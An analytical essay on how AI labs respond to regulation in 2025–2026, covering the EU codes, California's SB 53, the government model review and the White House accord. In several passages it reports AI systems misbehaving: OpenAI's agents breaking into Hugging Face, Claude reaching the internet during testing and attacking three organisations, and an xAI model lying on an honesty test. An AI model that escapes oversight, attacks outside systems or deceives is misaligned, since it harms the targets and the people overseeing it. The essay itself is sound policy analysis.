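In the summer of 2026 Meta signed a different European code, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content such as deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June, and the corresponding obligations under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. Google signed on 24 July. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported Meta's signature and described it as a smaller change of position than it appeared, because Meta had not accepted the code it refused in 2025. Meta and Google continued to criticise parts of the EU's approach to labelling.

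Both codes are voluntary and explain duties in the same Act, and the European Commission promised signatories of each that it would focus on whether they followed the code. Meta signed one and refused to sign the other. It therefore had no fixed objection to signing European codes, and the prospect of lighter scrutiny alone did not persuade it to sign in 2025.

The codes differ most obviously in content, since adding a mark to a generated image is a smaller demand than disclosing how a company trains its models and what it does about copyright. But the timing also differed. Fines were more than a year away in July 2025 and imminent in the summer of 2026. A company might sign a code it dislikes because penalties are close, even if it would have refused a similar one when they were distant. If Meta now signed the general-purpose code with the text unchanged, that would suggest the penalties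 were the reason.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or €3 billion for a company with sales of €100 billion. Such a fine would far exceed what a lab saves from a lighter burden of proof, so a lab that doubts its own methods now has more reason to rely on measures the AI Office has already approved.

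Because Meta didn't sign the code, it has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties. Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published what the company has filed, so outsiders can't tell whether it does roughly what the code requires anyway, or much less. A lab's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves.

Signatories continue to have a say in how the code is applied, through a taskforce they set up and the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed clauses that would let a lab consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors had begun doing so, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The AI Office answered that a lab could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and safeguards. A company outside the taskforce cannot argue there about what the measures mean.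 Because signing gives companies this influence, it is even harder to tell whether they sign out of respect for the procedure or out of self-interest.

The first serious test of the code involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Although both companies had signed the code, the Commission sent them requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was studying the answers.

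The dispute may depend on an exemption for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act applies to them, because both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) had reported the same disagreement in *'AI must remain under human direction'* in October.

If OpenAI or Anthropic relies on the exemption, that would not by itself show bad faith. The exemption is real and its limits are unclear, and a company that invokes it would still be treating the Act as binding, as Hurd's point about excuses suggests. How the companies handle the requests would be better evidence of their motives. A lab that hands over the logs of an escape while contesting the Commission's powers has given up something it could have fought to keep, whereas a lab that sends the minimum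 on the last permitted day is complying mostly to avoid a fine.

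## California's two frontier AI bills

California enacted a law on frontier models on its second attempt. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Technology companies, investors and some academics fought the first, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of experts to study the subject. A year after the veto, he signed the second bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which met much quieter opposition. The experts' work may have made SB 53 easier to accept, but the bill was also far milder than SB 1047.

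### What the two bills required

Both bills covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only very expensive models reach. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes their main provisions:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who it covered** | Developers of models above the threshold that cost over $100 million to train | Mainly developers above the threshold with yearly revenue over $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones |
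| **Safety measures** | Safeguards before training, including the ability to shut the model down | Measures the company chooses, publishes and must follow |
| **Release** | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, with a published summary of the risks |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Not required |
| **New regulator** | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

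Suppose a lab spent $200 million on computing power to train a model that later caused deaths. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $20 million, and the state's attorney general could also have sued for damages. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as breaking the lab's own safety framework or failing to report the incident, but none for the deaths themselves.

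SB 53 centres on that framework, in which a large developer explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most leading labs already published safety policies and reports on new models, though unevenly. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented the bill as a way to turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law.

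### What opponents said in 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 objected loudly, mostly to its content. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and trade groups warned that liability for harms would stifle small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would damage open-source development and academic research. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

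Anthropic was in between. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the public broadcaster KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because the required tests were too rigid and would soon be out of date.

OpenAI mainly argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier models. This objection is procedural because it concerns who decides, but California could not have met it by improving its hearings.

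The clearest complaint about how SB 1047 was made came from Governor Newsom, who wrote in his veto message that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings.

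### The working group

Newsom asked Li to lead the study jointly with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This gave Li, a prominent critic of the vetoed bill, a leading part in designing its replacement.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited anyone to comment through an online form. The reviewers it named included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is more sceptical of catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, came out on 17 June. It summarised the criticisms and listed the changes the group had made in response. This partly meets Daniels and Sabin's conditions, because critics could read the reasons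 and the group revised its text. The group's members were nearly all academics, so the labs had to make their case from outside the group.

The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check what they say. It supported outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. According to Transformer, these ideas mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

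Even opponents of SB 53 treated the report as an authority. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in a joint letter that the bill "could be better aligned with the final findings" of the working group. They then quoted its warning against deciding which developers to regulate by their size. These groups may have respected the working group while still opposing the bill, or they may have quoted it only where it helped them.

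Two people involved in the process have since joined AI labs, which could complicate how it looks in hindsight. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and Dean Ball, a well-known critic of SB 1047, works at OpenAI. Both men did some work on the report before they moved. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced either of them. But a company that already distrusted the process could point to Cuéllar's move, since Anthropic was the first big lab to endorse SB 53.

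### Concessions before the vote

Wiener built SB 53 around the working group's recommendations, but lawmakers changed the bill again before it passed. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. Besides reducing the fine, lawmakers removed outside audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will advise the legislature each year.

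Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The last major amendments are dated 5 September. The committee met on 11 September, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Politico reported in a headline that OpenAI and others had apparently had input into the changes. The terms were therefore settled in a hurried and partly private negotiation, not in the careful, public part of the process that produced a report.

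The bargaining also overrode some of the experts' advice. The group had emphasised independent evaluation, and the committee's staff acknowledged that the deleted audits were in line with this. Transformer concluded that the law was now more "trust" than "verify", since the state would depend on someone inside a company to reveal a broken promise. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections made such a disclosure less likely, because outside testers might notice a broken promise. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, similarly criticises the late changes to who qualifies.

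### Who changed their minds

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the final amendments. Amodei said the bill forced companies to be transparent about how they measured catastrophic risks, "something that Anthropic actually already does". He also liked its distinction between large and small companies. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", and argued that without a law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic also mentioned the working group with approval, but the reasons it elaborated on were the bill's content and competition between labs.

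Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation when Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta's statement did not cite how the law was made as a reason for its support. Weeks earlier, Meta had launched a political fund, Meta California, which Transformer described as an effort to discourage AI regulation, so the praise may have been a polite response to a law that required little.

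Ball also softened his position on SB 53. He thought it would not address what most people worry about, such as losing their jobs, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Ball has since argued, again on the basis of what the law requires, that its lack of prescribed standards may be a strength because the technology is changing so fast.

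OpenAI still preferred federal rules. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got part of what it wanted, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules in place of some of the state's. Congress had still not passed any such rules by December 2026, though several bills were pending. Andreessen Horowitz also continued to resist regulation. It and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with the same aim as Meta's.

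The trade groups stayed opposed too, although their joint letter thanked Wiener for trying "to find common ground". They now objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, to the risk of exposing trade secrets, and to whistleblower rules for a single industry. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said that some opponents were "just never going to be happy". Calvin was a partisan, but his remark fits the way the trade groups raised new objections after Wiener had addressed earlier ones.

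No frontier lab appears on the committee's list of registered opponents. Labs could raise their own concerns privately and leave public opposition to their trade associations, so it is hard to tell how strongly each lab still disagreed.

### Whether the better process won acceptance

The working group and the milder text came at the same time, so either could explain the drop in opposition. The last of the three conditions for crediting the procedure is again the hardest to meet. There is little reason to think that Anthropic or Meta would have fought the final text of SB 53 if Wiener had written it without any experts, since both could accept what it said.

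By September 2025, most of the large American labs had also signed the European code, which already required the most advanced developers to write safety frameworks. SB 53 then required developers to publish them. A law like this would have been a bigger change for the labs in 2024, regardless of how it was made.

Audits are the closest these bills come to testing the same requirement under two procedures. SB 1047 included audits, and it failed. The experts then reviewed the evidence, took comments and supported outside evaluation, but lawmakers still had to remove audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition. If the process had made companies much more willing to accept rules they disliked, the audits should have had a better chance of surviving. However, this tests opposition before a decision, and acceptance begins afterwards. A lobbyist who argues against audits while lawmakers are still offering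 concessions might advise the lab to cooperate once audits become law.

The process probably had more influence on the governor. SB 53 did little to address his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, since it kept the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. But it did address his complaint about evidence, and vetoing a bill based on a report he had commissioned would have been awkward. Newsom had other reasons to sign a milder bill. Jim Steyer, who founded the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the governor "needs money from the tech industry". Still, an expert process may help a rule pass by giving a hesitant politician a reason to support it, even if it does not change how the companies see the rule.

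### The first year of frameworks

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its maximum fine, $1 million, is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a vote made the largest difference to compliance when the fine was weak, so SB 53 should be a good test of whether respect for a procedure affects compliance. But companies may also comply to protect their reputations or avoid other lawsuits, and the law lets them choose many of their own obligations.

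Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before the law took effect. Just before that date, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, calls it much thinner than Anthropic's main safety policy. It defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to specific safeguards at each level. The more detailed promises stayed in the main policy, which is voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that policy's commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

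None of this seems to have violated SB 53, which does not require specific safeguards. But Anthropic, the only lab known to have endorsed the bill before it passed, kept its legally binding promises vague. It had told lawmakers that the law would hold companies to the commitments in their frameworks, and a company can reduce that accountability by promising less.

In May 2026, OpenAI also wrote a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies parts of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to specific legal duties. OpenAI, which had wanted to avoid California's requirements, therefore adopted an arrangement similar to that of the lab that had endorsed them, although OpenAI's document committed it to more.

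### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first accusation in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

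OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. Calvin and two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had misread it.

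OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it released with the model, which was late to clarify a legally binding promise. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore easily have fixed the wording beforehand, which makes carelessness or haste a likelier explanation than deliberate defiance. By Hurd's reasoning about excuses, OpenAI was also still treating the framework as binding.

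A second set of accusations followed in September. In its new framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. But its reports on three releases between June and September, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and had published evaluations under it. The Midas Project replied that those evaluations did not assess loss of control.

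This complaint looks stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers internally, SB 53 requires each new model to come with a summary of the risk assessments made under the framework. No court or regulator has published a ruling on either accusation.

### Google and xAI

Google also made a broad promise and interpreted it narrowly. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said Google had done further safety checks. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its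 own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but inferred from the timing.

xAI has the worst record of the four in Gallagher's account, but the main episode came before the law. In August 2025 its framework said that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It had a stronger incentive to keep such promises once SB 53 made them enforceable, and a later model scored 49 percent, just within the limit.

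xAI has also challenged another California transparency law in federal court. That law makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train their models, and xAI says it violates the US Constitution by exposing trade secrets and compelling speech. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj notes.

### The hack that the law missed

California said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported, though it seems like the kind of event the law was meant to reveal. The break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other provisions cover catastrophic harm, and deception of the developer that materially increases the risk of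 such harm. One concession to the bill's opponents limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, which may be why the law didn't require OpenAI to report this one.

In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026). A year earlier, the company had tried to avoid the state's requirements. The hack may have persuaded OpenAI that the rules were too weak, in which case it was no longer accepting a rule it opposed. It also had a damaged reputation to repair. And stricter rules could hurt its rivals more, because smaller companies may find it harder to pay for such safeguards, as an AI executive told Fortune (2026).

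Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He was also monitoring whether AI companies complied with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026), so Anthropic received attention even though it had endorsed SB 53.

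On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

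Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, OpenAI was publicly asking for a stronger law while giving investigators as little as it could. That would be evidence that it had not accepted the state's authority, though a company facing a large lawsuit has reason to be guarded even if it respects the investigators.

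### Comparing the labs that supported and opposed the law

So far OpenAI faces more accusations under SB 53 than Anthropic does, but that doesn't show that the law's supporters comply better. Anthropic's compliance framework contains fewer specific promises, so it is easier to follow. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. The allegations against OpenAI, Google and xAI also come mainly from this group, which registered its support for SB 53 and has to work from what companies publish.

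Support for regulation doesn't reliably predict a lab's conduct. Elon Musk publicly backed SB 1047, the stricter bill, but xAI, which he controls, released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying and later sued over a milder transparency law. There are too few companies, with only one clear early supporter among them, to tell whether a lab's position on the bill affected its conduct.

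Even a clear difference would not show that the process mattered. Anthropic agreed with most of SB 53, so its compliance is no evidence of how it would treat a law it disliked. The useful comparison would be between opponents who thought the process was fair and opponents who didn't, but the labs have said little publicly about what they thought of it. The state's first summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027, but SB 53 requires officials to anonymise and combine the information, so outsiders will not be able to use the summaries to compare labs.

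## Rules that a lab will follow only if its rivals do

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Jared Kaplan defended the decision by pointing to the company's competitors, not to how it had made the promise. This is an example of conditional compliance, in which a lab follows a rule only while it expects enough competitors to follow it too. A lab can respect the people who made a rule and still abandon the rule when a rival starts taking its customers.

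### When a lab would comply

A simple inequality, invented for illustration, separates the things a lab might weigh. The lab complies if

s + r + m ≥ c + k(1 − q)

- **s** is the expected penalty that the lab avoids by complying.
- **r** is what it gains commercially, for instance from hospitals that prefer tested models.
- **m** is the weight it gives to a fair process, meaning the most it would give up out of respect for how the rule was made.
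- **c** is the cost of complying.
- **k** is what it would lose to competitors if it complied and none of them did.
- **q** is the share of rivals it expects to comply.

Everything except q is in millions of dollars. Suppose that s is 4, r is 3, c is 10 and k is 20. If the lab expects 90 percent of its rivals to comply, it expects to lose 2 to competitors, so the right side is 12. The penalty and the commercial gain add up to 7, so m, the lab's respect for the process, has to be 5. If the lab expects only half its rivals to comply, the right side rises to 20 and m has to be 13.

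If all the labs trust the process, and this raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the weight needed falls from 13 to 7. A lab with an m of 8 would now comply, although it respects the process no more than before. A good procedure can therefore work by changing what labs expect of each other, as the experiments on voted rules also suggested.

These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If every lab had an m of 6, each would comply only if it expected at least 85 percent of the others to. All would comply if they all expected 90 percent compliance, and none would if they expected 50 percent.

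Verification may do more to secure compliance than either respect or trust. If inspectors could show each lab what its rivals were doing, q might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and s might rise from 4 to 9 because cheats would be easier to catch. Both sides of the inequality would then equal 12, and even a lab that cared nothing for the process would comply. But inspectors might also discover that rivals were cheating, and a lab that had been complying in good faith might then stop.

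The inequality treats rivals as interchangeable, although one fast competitor can do more damage than four slow ones, and it treats compliance as all or nothing, although a lab can run a required test carelessly. It has no term for a lab's own belief that the rule prevents accidents. It also treats m and q as independent, but a lab's respect for a rule may shrink as rivals defect, because on the principle of fair play it owes less to rivals who break the rules. Nobody has measured m for any AI company. The inequality is useful mainly for working out which term a particular pledge or law would change.

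### The employees' letter

In July 2026, the labs' own staff described the problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324.

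According to a rough count from the first evening, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. xAI was notably absent. A lab trying to estimate q would have learned more from this about what its rivals' staff wanted than about what their executives would do.

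The letter represented people inside the American labs. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at Chinese labs were not among the prominent signatories, and the public had no part in it. Open-weight developers had a strong stake in the subject, because nobody can slow down work on a model that anyone can download. Only days earlier, some labs had backed a separate letter in favour of open-weight models, but Anthropic did not sign it.

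Signing the letter didn't require anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praises it for letting people sign without deciding whether a slowdown was necessary yet. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Both descriptions imply that the signers consented to a mild request, so their signatures don't show that anyone would accept a limit they disliked.

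The letter asked for something the labs could not easily provide for themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed it, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, so a lab might have to break antitrust law to join a voluntary pact unless the government approved it.

Labs do sometimes slow down alone. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He did not wait for rivals to do the same, presumably because continuing to train a system that had just attacked another company seemed worse than losing some time. A frightening enough accident can therefore override a lab's tendency to restrain itself only if its rivals do.

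### Government model review

A month before the letter, the US government had begun to influence when labs released their models. An executive order of 2 June directed officials to design a voluntary review, in which companies would give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said the review was not a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

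On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The public release followed on 9 July. This is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of a lab complying with a decision it disliked, but it is poor evidence of acceptance. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank generally opposes the administration, but its reading of these events is convincing. The export controls had raised s in the inequality so far that the other terms hardly mattered.

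Meta was slower to join. On 24 June the White House was still urging it to submit its models, although OpenAI, Google and others already did so, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. By 4 August Meta was at the White House meeting where companies agreed to the review framework. It may have joined because it had less to lose once its main rivals had joined, or because it feared the treatment Anthropic had received. Both circumstances changed in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. We also can't tell from Meta's agreement how many models it has submitted.

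That meeting was closed, and the administration decided not to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that some smaller companies attended along with Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Both accounts could be true if the smaller companies attended only part of the event.

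The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan describes two opposite worries about this. Open-weight developers could avoid a delay that their closed competitors face, and the Chinese models that concern Washington most would be exempt. But customers might come to prefer government-approved models, and even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit theirs.

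On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by ARI (2026), they accepted that national security might justify withholding some of the text. They argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

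Secrecy also makes the review less effective at assuring labs that their rivals will comply. A developer that wasn't briefed on the framework cannot know what its competitors agreed to, so it has no good reason to raise its estimate of q. According to Nolan's source, even the people who were briefed did not get clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the tests that determine which models the framework covers. A lab could therefore hold back a model for 30 days and then see a rival release a similar one on the ground that the framework didn't cover it.

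The labs may still have preferred the framework to what came before it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the prospect of "defined criteria, timelines" in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). After a summer of sudden requests, a company might accept a fixed 30-day wait because it could at least plan for one. That would be a commercial reason, but it depends on the procedure being predictable.

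### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of several AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page document. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration called the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump, who prefers to call AI "Super Intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

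*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

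The accord creates no legal duties and no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that felt bound would have to be motivated by moral obligation alone, without the threat of penalties. That obligation would not need to be strong, since the accord lets each company decide most of the details and Illinois already requires yearly outside audits. The companies most likely signed because the terms were mild and they agreed with them.

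The companies were probably also under pressure to sign. Three of the six had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and refusing to promise better controls would have looked bad. The invitation also came from a president whose administration had taken one signatory's products off the market in June. But nothing in the executives' public remarks suggests they signed because they thought a White House meeting was a fair way to make rules for the industry.

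Those who did not take part included the Chinese labs, developers who mainly publish open-weight models, and campaign groups. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but was not among the six. Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute was still fairly positive about the result. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls it a step toward self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between the labs would reduce the risks.

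The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. The precedent for a pledge leading to more is discouraging. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress still had not passed any for frontier models.

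There is little evidence of what the companies have done since the accord. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, but it had promised this more than two weeks before the accord. News of OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers came two days after the signing, but the accord doesn't regulate what staff may tell outside evaluators. Neither case is evidence that the accord changed a company's behaviour.

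### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had published a more demanding plan that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), whose three steps happen to match different values of q. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators such as METR much the same access as employees. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, requires the other labs in democratic countries to take part, and the third requires China's participation.

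The first step, embedding evaluators in labs, is meant to make the others possible. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. If every lab had them, each could learn from a third party whether its rivals were keeping their commitments. A lab that acts alone gains less, because it reveals its own conduct without learning anything about its rivals' conduct.

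At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace overall. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

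Amodei also describes how Anthropic tries to influence its rivals without any rule. When a recruit joins because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the competition for staff raises r, the commercial gain from behaving well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

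Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, the same charge that the 28 organisations had made against his own administration's secret framework. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had raised a similar suspicion about the first essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

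It is reasonable to suspect that Amodei's proposals favor Anthropic, because a common slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. In the invented example, if the slowdown raised the leader's r from 3 to 8, the leader would comply at a q of 0.9 even if it had no respect for the process. Embedded evaluators would also burden a small lab more than a large one. On the other hand, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Amodei may well be sincere and still propose rules that suit Anthropic, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules but not to reject them.

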